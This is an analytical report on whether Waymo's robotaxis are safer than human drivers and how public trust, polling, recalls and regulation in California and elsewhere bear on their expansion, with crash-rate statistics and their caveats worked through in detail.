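The DMV's order took effect on November 11, but the department did not announce it until November 17. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed the two recalls on November 19. The company stressed that the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). That is a fair point about the harm so far, but road workers still have good reason to object to cars entering their closed lanes.

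The other recall did follow a collision. A Waymo was obeying a police officer's directions at a junction when something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed the update on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

#### Did any of this change opinion?

No pollster appears to have published a survey timed to measure the effect of any of these incidents. The closest evidence is two national YouGov polls, one taken before the school-bus recall, the power cut and the Santa Monica collision, and the other after. In the second poll, enthusiasm for driverless cars was higher and fewer people were worried.

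The incidents could still have hurt trust, since enthusiasm might have risen further without them. They may also have had large effects in some places. Families in Austin had more reason to follow the school-bus violations than people in states without robotaxis, but a national poll of about 1,100 people includes too few Austin residents to detect a change there. No comparable national poll has measured opinion since the freeway order.

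### A worse reputation and more potential customers

In YouGov's brand data for 2026, Waymo's impression score, or net feeling about the company, declined while consideration of its service grew faster. Neither score quite measures trust, so the two trends need not conflict.

Waymo's impression score can fall while more people consider using it, even if nobody changes their mind about the company. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 20 like Waymo, 10 dislike it and 70 have no opinion, and that eight of the 100 would consider using it. After a year of expansion and news coverage, 25 like it, 20 dislike it and 12 would consider using it. The impression score, which is likes minus dislikes, has halved from +10 to +5 because, of the 15 people who formed an opinion, 10 dislike the company and five like it.

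Some people may also have come to like Waymo less but become more willing to ride. A resident who read about the school buses could think worse of the company and still want a cheap ride home once the service reached their city. Others may have decided that the car drives well on ordinary streets and badly through roadworks, which would be well-calibrated trust. YouGov's headline scores cannot separate these possibilities. Comparing cities where Waymo launched in 2026 with cities it had served for years would help, because it would show whether consideration rose even where the service was not new.

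Waymo's ride numbers don't reflect the risk it faces from people who dislike the company. People who would consider riding bring in revenue, but opponents can vote, attend hearings and complain to regulators without ever becoming customers. Cruise still had willing passengers when it lost its permits in October 2023.

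## Are robotaxis safer than human drivers, and does knowing it change minds?

On city streets, Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo puts the reduction at 82%, and an independent study found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. Most Americans still think an average human driver is safer than a driverless car. Some of that caution is reasonable, because the evidence covers only one company and is not yet enough to show whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes.

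### Waymo's latest figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
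| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row is based on very few crashes. Waymo's figures imply about three, while average drivers would have had 58 over the same distance. With a count of three, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The real number could also be higher than three, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get one in time.

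The largest reduction is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had 404. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found the same pattern in Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end collisions, where Waymo had 88 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

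Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to analyse claims from 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives reductions of 86% and 90% compared with drivers of the newest vehicles, so better safety equipment explains little of the difference. According to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, the US insurers' association NAMIC still wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers price automated miles differently.

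### How to compare a robotaxi with a human driver

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which examined crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between July 2021 and December 2024.

The researchers first had to count the same kind of crash for robotaxis and human drivers. Robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, including a scrape from a kerb or a parking entrance, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. After they removed duplicates, incidents away from public roads and crashes with a human driving, 736 crashes remained across all companies. They judged 159 of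 these, or 22%, definitely or possibly serious enough to report. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64.

The next step is to divide crashes by distance:

Waymo: 64 / 49.96 million miles ≈ 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers: 901,525 / 221,992 million miles ≈ 4.06 per million miles

The first rate is 0.32 times the second, which means Waymo had 68% fewer crashes, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75% fewer.

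The human figure counts vehicles in crashes, so a collision between two cars counts twice. This matches Waymo's rate, which counts each Waymo car in a crash as one vehicle. Many published figures count collisions instead. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, gives a national rate of about 2.1 crashes per million miles. Waymo's 1.28 would look only 39% lower than that, and much of the apparent change would come from mixing two units.

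Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than human drivers', but two crashes in about half a million miles are too few to support a firm conclusion.

#### Could the researchers have misjudged the crashes?

The comparison between Waymo and human drivers depends on a subjective judgment about which crashes a person would report. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the IIHS sample. If all of them counted, Waymo's rate would be 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. The two rates would be equal if about 203 of the crashes (55%) were considered reportable, but the researchers counted only 17%.

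A check against police records also supports the researchers' conclusion. Across all companies, 16% of the crashes they considered too minor to report had some police involvement. If the same share of Waymo's minor crashes should have been counted, its total would rise from 64 to about 113, and its crash rate would still be 44% below that of human drivers.

### Where the comparison is open to dispute

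#### The company supplies the data

Waymo's researchers wrote most of the studies behind its safety page. They have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the crash lists and mileage. Independent researchers wrote the IIHS study, but it still depends on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. For Waymo's crash rate to match the human rate, its cars would have had to drive fewer than 16 million miles, instead of the 50 million it published. An overstatement that large seems very unlikely, especially because Waymo also files mileage with California's regulators.

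The wording of crash reports is a subtler problem. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used an AI model to classify reports from all operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these from the companies' descriptions. People who read the same descriptions, as the IIHS researchers did, could also adopt some of the companies' framing.

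For rear-end crashes, Jang therefore relied on the points of contact. In the more serious ones, automated cars ran into the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles also hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, but the confidence interval just includes no difference.

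#### Which human drivers?

In San Francisco, the safety comparison depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. Waymo uses a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo corrects for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to police, which raises its benchmark by about half. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, while the IIHS averaged across an urban area that includes Oakland and other nearby places.

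Waymo's method is the closer match in principle, but it depends more on modelling. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90% below Waymo's own benchmark and 47% below the IIHS one. The cars do better against both benchmarks, but the size of their advantage is quite uncertain. Across all cities, removing the correction for unreported crashes would reduce Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%.

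The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. That average is the right comparison for a city that wants to know what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving. A sober, attentive person has less to gain from taking a robotaxi instead of driving, although they would need an injury-crash rate 82% below average to match Waymo's. A comparison with taxi and ride-hailing drivers would be more useful for passengers. Researchers have compared robotaxis with Uber drivers in San Francisco, but Waymo says no public data allow such a comparison across a wide range of crash outcomes.

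#### Easier roads

Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see it as a limitation that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The IIHS researchers excluded freeways for both groups, but 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of human drivers' crashes. Lower speeds make crashes less severe, but busy streets may make them more frequent, so this difference could bias the overall rate in either direction.

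Neither comparison is a good guide to driving in snow, which is rare in these cities, or on freeways, because Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets. So a regular passenger could accept the whole crash record and still support California's freeway ban.

#### Empty cars

In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. An empty car has no passenger to injure, so its crashes look milder even if it drives no better. Among the more serious driverless crashes that Jang examined, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty automated car and 44% of those with an occupied one. The share for human drivers was 66%. Empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in severity between automated and human-driven vehicles, but a substantial gap remains when they are excluded.

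Waymo's safety record also looks better per mile than per trip because its cars drive many miles empty. If the share of empty miles everywhere matched California's 47.9%, Waymo would have about 1.29 injury crashes per million miles with a rider aboard, which is 66% below the human benchmark instead of 82%. This calculation is fair when a robotaxi trip replaces one in a private car, but not when comparing robotaxis with human taxis, whose drivers also cover many miles between passengers.

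### Too few miles to settle deaths

The IIHS studied 50 million driverless miles and found no fatal crashes. This is weak evidence, because human drivers in the same cities would have had only about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of covering those miles without one.

Waymo has driven more than five times as far since it began, a total of 271.3 million miles. At the human rate in the IIHS study, that distance would have produced about six fatal crashes. Kothari reported in January 2026 that Waymo's cars had been involved in some fatal crashes, but did not give a number or say who was at fault. The three serious crashes in Waymo's own figures could include deaths. If all three were fatal, that would be half the expected number, but a fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes about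 15% of the time.

The safer the cars are, the fewer miles researchers need to confirm it. If Waymo's cars have 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, roughly 390 million miles would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they have 50% fewer, the same chance would require about 1.2 billion miles. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it could reach 390 million in early 2027. Reaching 1.2 billion would take more than four years at that pace, or less if the fleet grows as planned.

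### What other operators publish

The IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) notes that companies must report crashes to the federal government but not how far they drive. IIHS researchers counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies, but without mileage these counts don't show how safe each company's cars are.

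*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that crash reports are useful for spotting incidents but unsuitable for ranking systems, because a company that drives more has more opportunities to crash. Mileage figures without crash counts are just as unsuitable. Neither Didi nor Avride publishes figures that would allow a comparison.

Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Even with Waymo excluded, automated cars rarely ran into the vehicle ahead, although few such crashes remained in the data and the estimate is imprecise. This suggests that other companies' cars may share some of Waymo's strengths. But the mix of crash types doesn't show how often those cars crash, so a passenger in Dallas or Wuhan has no good reason to assume that Waymo's 82% applies to another company's car.

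### What people believe about safety

In May 2026, YouGov asked Americans whether a car driven by an average person or a driverless car was currently safer to ride in. Sixty-five percent chose the car with a human driver, 7% chose the driverless car, and the rest saw no difference or were unsure. Thirty-four percent expected more deaths and injuries on the road if driverless cars became widespread, and 21% expected fewer. People were almost evenly split on which would be safer in 50 years, with 34% choosing the average driver and 30% the driverless car.

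Thirty-eight percent of respondents thought driverless cars were safer than five years earlier, while 22% thought they were less safe. But only 17% named fewer accidents as an advantage of a driverless taxi, compared with 45% who named not having to tip.

YouGov asked about driverless cars in general, and some people may have been thinking of private cars with driver assistance, so the poll does not show that 65% of Americans are wrong about Waymo. YouGov also ran the poll two months before the IIHS released its study, when the main evidence on recent driverless miles came from Waymo or its partners. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called the independent result a milestone for earning public trust. Waymo's impression score had still declined by October, though other news could have outweighed the study.

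#### Do people just prefer their own driving?

Many drivers think they are better than average. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, confirmed this among US drivers and found that most wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they believed their own driving to be before they would ride in one. They could therefore still consider a car that is safer than the average driver less safe than driving themselves.

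But this belief explains little of YouGov's result. When the alternative to a driverless car was "a car driven by you", 72% chose the human driver, only seven points more than when the driver was an average person.

Loss of control also explains only part of the distrust. Passengers do not control a car that someone else is driving, yet 81% said they would feel safe in one, compared with 29% in a driverless car. They may feel safer with a human driver because they could speak to the driver, or because the driver shares the danger. They also expect machines to fail in unfamiliar ways, and 53% named difficulty with unexpected situations as a disadvantage of driverless taxis.

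#### How safe would be safe enough?

People often demand that self-driving vehicles be much safer than human drivers before they accept them. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some considered the risk from human drivers, and others the same levels of risk from self-driving vehicles. From the answers, the researchers estimated that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk.

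Waymo's injury-crash rate is 5.6 times lower than its human benchmark, so it would meet the first standard but fall far short of the second. The IIHS ratio, which uses a broader measure, implies that Waymo is only about three times as safe, so it would meet neither. But answers to hypothetical questions may not predict behaviour, since thousands of people rode in Waymo's cars before anyone could have shown that the cars met either standard.

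In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) reported three studies with 4,566 participants. They traced extreme safety demands to people's high opinion of their own driving and to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's judgment even when it performs better than a person's. Both were hard to overcome. The researchers suggested that advocates of automated vehicles may have emphasized safety too much. The industry may find that advice hard to follow because its strongest evidence is its crash record.

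### Can safety information change minds?

A favourable safety report should change a careful person's mind less if it comes from a robotaxi company than if it comes from an independent researcher. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that robotaxis are much safer than human drivers. If an independent body would publish a favourable report 90% of the time when the cars are much safer and 15% of the time when they aren't, reading one should raise the reader's confidence to 60%. If a company would publish one 95% of the time when its cars are much safer and 70% of the time when they aren't, confidence should rise only to about 25%. A reader can therefore understand a company's statistics and still have good reason to discount them.

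The Policy Lab's experiment gives little reason to expect crash rates to have a large effect on people's opinions, since positive news coverage did not change them. But people may respond differently to crash rates than to news articles, because some may find the rates more objective and others may find them harder to picture. A more direct experiment would show two groups the same 68% figure, attributing it to Waymo for one and to the IIHS for the other, and compare both with a group that saw no figure.

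JD Power's confidence index stayed flat even though Waymo's record grew by more than 200 million miles between 2024 and 2026, which also suggests that publishing statistics is not enough to change minds. But most people have probably never seen that record, so the index does not show that they would reject it. The San Franciscans who support driverless services because they consider the cars safer than human drivers could have formed that view by reading statistics or by watching the cars in the street.

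### Is low trust a mistake?

The case that robotaxis are safer rests on the number of people who get hurt. Peña told the Senate that about 40,000 people die on US roads each year. A person who avoids a safer car because of a false belief slightly increases the risk to themselves and others. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reports that Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, spent weeks studying Waymo's data and found large reductions in injury crashes, which the article presents as a case for treating the technology as a public health breakthrough. Waymo's figures, the insurance claims and the IIHS study now conflict with the belief that an average driver is safer on ordinary trips on the city streets where Waymo operates.

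For one passenger, though, a mistaken belief about safety adds little risk. Waymo's figures imply about one injury crash per 350,000 rides of average length (4.25 miles), compared with one per 62,000 for an average human driver. Someone who took 100 rides a year with human drivers instead would be in one extra injury crash about every 760 years. Across 500,000 rides a week, the same difference comes to about 340 injury crashes a year, so a mistaken belief matters much more when voters or regulators act on it than when a nervous passenger calls an ordinary taxi.

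Crash rates also don't capture every safety problem. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. The data include blocked ambulances and drives into closed lanes only if someone is hurt in a crash. Waymo says that its crash comparison is not meant to establish whether the cars are "safe enough", which it decides through its internal safety process. Teoh and colleagues also caution that fewer crashes than human drivers do not by themselves make a service safe.

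The best argument for caution is that a whole fleet can fail together. Human drivers make mistakes largely independently of one another, so their average crash rate is stable over millions of miles. Waymo's cars share software, so one faulty release can affect many of them at once, as happened with school buses. The confidence intervals above account for chance in the number of crashes, but they apply to future driving only if the cars keep driving as they have, and a new release could suddenly change that.

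Mileage is an even weaker guide to how robotaxis handle large disruptions, because Waymo's 271 million miles include many junctions but very few events like the San Francisco power cut. A resident could accept every figure in Waymo's crash record and still reasonably ask what several thousand driverless cars would do after an earthquake.

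## What can operators and regulators do to earn trust?

Operators can explain what a car is doing, deal properly with complaints and expand in stages. Regulators can demand evidence before a launch, publish records and restrict a service that goes wrong. Researchers have tested very few of these measures for their effect on trust. The best evidence is on screens and explanations inside the car, and much of it comes from simulators. The evidence for staged rollouts and local control comes mostly from polls and interviews, which show what people want but not whether getting it would make them more trusting.

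Some measures could also raise trust without making the cars safer. That may do little harm when people trust a good service too little, but it is dangerous when the service has a serious fault.

| Measure | Evidence that it changes trust | Likely effect on safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screens and explanations | Experiments and riders' accounts | Little or none |
| Stop button and human support | Riders' opinions | Helps in some emergencies |
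| Refunds and replies to complaints | No direct evidence | None, unless the company fixes the fault |
| Safety drivers first | Polls and interviews | Protects people during testing |
| Withdrawal from difficult conditions | Interviews, with mixed views | Immediate improvement |
| Crash reports and audits | Polls showing demand for reports | Indirect, by exposing faults |
| Training for emergency crews | No direct evidence | Shorter delays |
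| A local say | Polls and one study of nuclear power | Depends on what local officials decide |

### Screens and explanations

Passengers in the Guangzhou studies said the screen helped them trust the car. One rider interviewed by Deng and He noticed that the car's map marked roadworks with a red icon. The icon doesn't prove that the car will drive through the roadworks well, because a car can have a closure on its map and still handle the cones badly.

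Current systems do little to explain odd behaviour. One of Deng and He's riders kept getting the message that traffic was "a bit complex". Another rider's robotaxi met a second one at a turn, and the two blocked each other for 10 or 20 minutes while the screen repeated that there was a car ahead. The message was true but useless to the rider, who needed to know whether anyone was resolving the blockage. Most riders wanted explanations for unusual events, such as hard braking or a breakdown, and some also wanted them for ordinary lane changes.

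Experiments suggest that explanations can help. Deng and He cite Gu and colleagues, who found that detailed written explanations helped keep passengers' sense of safety stable during incidents. They also cite a virtual-reality experiment in which Brandt and colleagues gave passengers messages as text, as text with audio, or as text with audio and a human avatar. Trust rose as the messages became richer, but an avatar doesn't affect how the car drives, so passengers trusted the car more without being any safer. Richer messages may not work everywhere, because in a survey by Liu and colleagues, people most trusted the robotaxis that did the least to engage their emotions.

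Kaufman (2025), in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, used simulated drives to study errors in a car's explanations and found that their effect on riders' trust depended on the driving situation. An operator that tests its explanations only on quiet streets could therefore misjudge how much an error would matter elsewhere.

A robotaxi company could run a better test by turning on detailed explanations for a random half of its trips. It should also check whether passengers get better at predicting what the car cannot handle, since an explanation that only reassures people would make their trust less accurate.

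### Stop buttons and human help

Three in four Americans want to be able to take manual control if something goes wrong, according to Batur and Pendyala, and people who have ridden in an automated car want it just as much. A driverless taxi cannot safely offer this to everyone, because the passenger may be drunk, blind or too young to drive. Avride's crashes also showed that even an employee at the wheel may not have time to step in. A stop button is more realistic, because it lets the passenger end the ride while the software still chooses where to pull over.

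Passengers need to be able to find the emergency controls and know how to use them. On one of Deng and He's own rides, the car slowed so much that the researcher panicked and wanted to get out, but could not see an emergency button. The researcher eventually found a phone icon on the screen, and a remote safety driver took over and stopped the car, but nobody explained what had gone wrong. Deng and He also found conflicting instructions for leaving in an emergency. The safety video showed a door-release button, while the instructions on the door were to pull the handle twice. Pony.ai's cars had an SOS button above the front passenger seat, but the researchers found nothing in the car that explained it.

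One rider wanted a physical button that would work without a network connection, and another wanted safety instructions before the car arrived. Both would help in an emergency even if they didn't raise trust. They would also address a common worry, since 58% of vehicle owners in JD Power's 2026 survey were concerned about how self-driving vehicles handle emergencies. But no study has shown that a button raises trust on real trips, and one that connects passengers to slow or unhelpful staff could lower it.

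### Complaints and fixes

In 2021, Waymo said that its team reviewed all rider feedback and used it to improve the service. This may well lead to better cars, but riders cannot tell unless the company tells them what it did with their feedback. One rider in Deng and He's study wondered what a rating measured, because the cars are nearly identical and a low score is really a judgment on the software. Deng and He recommend sending feedback to the people responsible for each part of the system and showing riders what came of it. They have not tested whether this would raise trust.

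A refund is a reasonable response to a bad drop-off, which wastes the rider's time and money. It helps much less after a frightening ride, because the passenger still doesn't know whether the car will do the same thing again. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues found that apologies worked better than denials after apparent incompetence, so a company that admits a fault and names the update that corrected it may have a good chance of repairing trust. The update has to work, though. Waymo assured Austin's school district that it had fixed the school-bus fault, and its cars then passed more buses.

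Companies could test which response to complaints works best by randomly giving people who complain a refund, an explanation of how the problem was fixed, or both, and then comparing the groups' later bookings and trust.

### Safety drivers and small areas

A staged rollout limits the harm an unproven system can do and lets the public get used to the cars. One rider in China told Deng and He it was reassuring that companies opened the service city by city, with safety operators aboard at first. Another trusted the cars more because they kept to well-tested routes.

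California requires these stages. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, complete another 50,000 without one, and prepare a safety case before it can apply for commercial deployment.

Fifty thousand miles is a short distance for judging safety. At the human rate of 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles in the IIHS study, drivers would have this many crashes over that distance:

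0.05 × 4.06 ≈ 0.2

A fleet as crash-prone as human drivers would have an 82% chance of completing a phase without a reportable crash, and a fleet that crashed five times as often would still have a 36% chance. Regulators therefore have to rely more on the safety case and on more common events, such as hard braking and takeovers by the safety driver.

#### The Toronto poll

Waymo began testing in Toronto in October 2026. In mid-November, the polling firm Liaison Strategies surveyed 1,000 residents by automated telephone call. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports that 64% supported tests with a human driver, while 36% supported paid rides without one and 51% opposed them. The firm finished the survey two days before California announced its freeway order, so that news cannot explain the result.

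The driver doesn't account for all of the 28-point drop in support, because one question was about a test and the other about a paid service. When the pollster asked what should happen next, 30% chose driverless rides in selected areas, 11% an ongoing paid service, 35% more testing with a driver, and 18% an end to testing. In total, 41% would accept some driverless rides and 53% would not.

Price also affected residents' choices. If a Waymo and a car with a driver both cost $20, 15% would choose the Waymo, rising to 27% if the Waymo cost $5 less. A discount could therefore attract customers without increasing their trust in the cars or making the cars safer.

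#### Do safety drivers teach the public anything?

The objection that this first stage teaches people nothing about a driverless service is partly true. Passengers can rely on the employee, and a pedestrian cannot tell whether the software or the employee decided to give way. People also don't learn what happens when a car stalls with nobody aboard to move it, or when a passenger can get help only from a remote agent.

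But passengers can still learn how the car brakes, changes lanes and behaves around cyclists, which is what changed people's trust during the Guangzhou rides. In the Phoenix-area trial for older and disabled people, participants came to believe they would be comfortable without a safety driver. An operator could test this prediction by asking the same riders about their trust just before and just after it removed the safety driver. A sharp fall would suggest that they had been trusting the safety driver.

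The objection is a good reason to add a small driverless stage between supervised tests and a full launch, but not to skip testing with a safety driver, whose main job is to prevent crashes.

### Withdrawing from difficult conditions

After California's order, Waymo stopped freeway trips in five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A pause like this removes the danger at once, regardless of its effect on trust. Pausing in storms would also suit the 29% of Americans who told YouGov in 2025 they would be comfortable in a driverless taxi only in good weather.

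Some riders take it as a bad sign when a company suspends service in bad weather. One of Deng and He's interviewees complained that companies stay in their "comfort zone" and give up when the weather gets worse. Suspending service may lose this rider's trust, but a rider who concludes that the cars can't yet cope with storms is right, and their lower trust better matches what the cars can do.

Resuming freeway service is harder to get right. Potter notes that the November halt was Waymo's second on California freeways in 2026. Before resuming again, the company could publish the tests its cars must pass and let the regulator confirm the results. Nobody has measured whether this would restore trust, but it would make it harder for Waymo to announce a fix too early.

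### What people want from regulators

In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 71% of Americans wanted more regulation of driverless cars, including 49% who wanted much more. Only 6% wanted less. People aged 65 and over were the most likely to want much more regulation, at 73%, compared with 30% of those under 30.

Some people who want more regulation are not seeking a ban. Since 51% of respondents opposed driverless taxis in their own city or town, at least 20% must have wanted more regulation without opposing the taxis. Three in four Americans in Batur and Pendyala's survey, riders and non-riders alike, also wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport.

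Regulators cannot meet some public demands without ending driverless service. YouGov's *Driverless cars face skeptical US public* reports an earlier poll in which 85% of Americans supported special safety tests for driverless cars, but 79% also supported requiring a human backup driver.

#### California and the federal government

California's 2026 rules respond to complaints from police and fire crews. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. Each year, companies must also update their plans for working with emergency crews.

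The state will also fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). That limit looks too generous, because a delay of a few minutes can matter to a patient in an ambulance. In March, Waymos in Austin held up ambulances for several minutes, and a similar incident in California would probably not lead to a fine.

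Since July 1, police in California have been able to issue a notice when a robotaxi appears to break a traffic law. The company must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman said he thinks what matters is what happens after a citation. He said a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, but accepted that keeping a tally of citations might be enough to change its behaviour.

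The DMV can also restrict how many cars a company runs, where and how fast they drive, and in what weather. The freeway order was one such restriction, whereas in 2023 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether. Narrower restrictions let a regulator act early on one fault without closing a service that works well elsewhere. But the DMV took six days to announce the freeway order, and people who depend on a regulator to watch the companies need to hear promptly what it finds.

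The federal government sets vehicle safety standards and leaves testing and passenger services to the states. NHTSA's crash reports, investigations and recalls mostly come after something has gone wrong. California now requires companies to report mileage, which NHTSA does not require, as well as system failures, hard braking and stuck cars. If the DMV publishes these figures, researchers could calculate crash rates for more companies, and residents could see how often cars block the road without crashing.

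Texas requires less of companies, which certify in writing that their cars can obey traffic laws and reach a safe condition if the system fails. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) covers a survey by SAVE-US, which campaigns on the safety of automated vehicles. Between 80% and 83% of respondents in Austin, Dallas and Houston wanted companies to report all collisions to government agencies, and 72% to 79% wanted mandatory fines for malfunctions.

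Companies already have to report most collisions to NHTSA, so many of these people may not have known about the rule. Crash reports can help outsiders find faults, but they do little to build trust among people who don't know the reports exist.

Researchers have not tested whether independent audits raise trust in robotaxis. Audits can also mislead passengers, who may see that TÜV SÜD has audited Waymo's safety case program and think the firm approved the cars.

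#### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a national system for authorising self-driving passenger services and deciding who is liable for them. A service that works like a taxi also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which gives British cities a power that San Diego is still asking for.

In March 2026, BMG Research surveyed 1,540 Britons, and a clear majority wanted the government to set rules before robotaxi services expanded, according to Highways News' *Britons 'cautious but curious' about driverless taxis*. Seventy percent said the vehicles must be fully accessible, with features such as wheelchair ramps. Such features would give disabled people a practical reason to believe that a company cares about them.

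China authorises robotaxis through city-level permits. In 2025, Shenzhen gave Pony.ai its first permit for driverless commercial service across the whole city. Some of the riders Deng and He interviewed trusted the cars partly because the government had allowed them, and one assumed that any car on the market must have reached a certain level. A permit can raise trust even if the tests behind it are weak, but it makes trust more accurate only if unsafe companies fail to get one.

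#### Does a local veto build trust?

The closest evidence comes from students in Slovic's study, who responded strongly to only one piece of good news about an imaginary nuclear plant, which was that a local board could shut it down. Robotaxis are a different technology, and students' reactions to invented news may not predict how a city would react. Still, the result suggests that residents would value real power over a robotaxi service more than being consulted about it.

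California's new rules let local officials keep robotaxis out of an area during an emergency, but do not let them decide whether the service should run. A local veto would answer the objection that residents have too little say. It would not in itself make the cars safer, and a city could use it to block a service that reduces injuries.

### How fast should robotaxis expand?

When JD Power's confidence index did not rise in 2026, Bryan Reimer of MIT called for open performance data and clear accountability. He thinks companies need more than better engineering, larger pilots and public education. He also suggested that cities and states might do best by "scaling only where evidence supports confidence". On this view, slower growth protects public acceptance as well as safety.

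The industry's answer is that delay costs lives, because people keep travelling with human drivers who crash more often. Waymo plans to grow from roughly 4,000 cars to 20,000. If each car drives about 50,000 miles a year, the extra 16,000 would cover 800 million miles, about 417 million of them with a rider aboard at California's current share. Suppose each trip replaces one in a private car. Using the injury-crash rates from Waymo's own comparison, the number of crashes avoided in a year would be:

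417 × 3.77 − 800 × 0.67 ≈ 1,036

A year's delay would therefore mean about 1,000 more injury crashes, or fewer if many passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. The estimate applies only to Waymo and to city streets like those where it already drives.

Reimer's supporters can reply that moving too fast may cause a longer delay, as it did for Cruise, which lost more than a year of driverless service. Suppose careful growth takes six months longer but prevents a two-year shutdown that faster growth might provoke. Faster growth would then cause more delay on average if the chance of a shutdown were above 25% (6 ÷ 24). Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, or of how much careful growth would reduce it.

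Regulators can let robotaxi services expand at different rates depending on the company and the type of road. California could let Waymo add cars in San Francisco, keep those cars off freeways until they can handle lane closures, and make other companies' growth depend on their crash rates.
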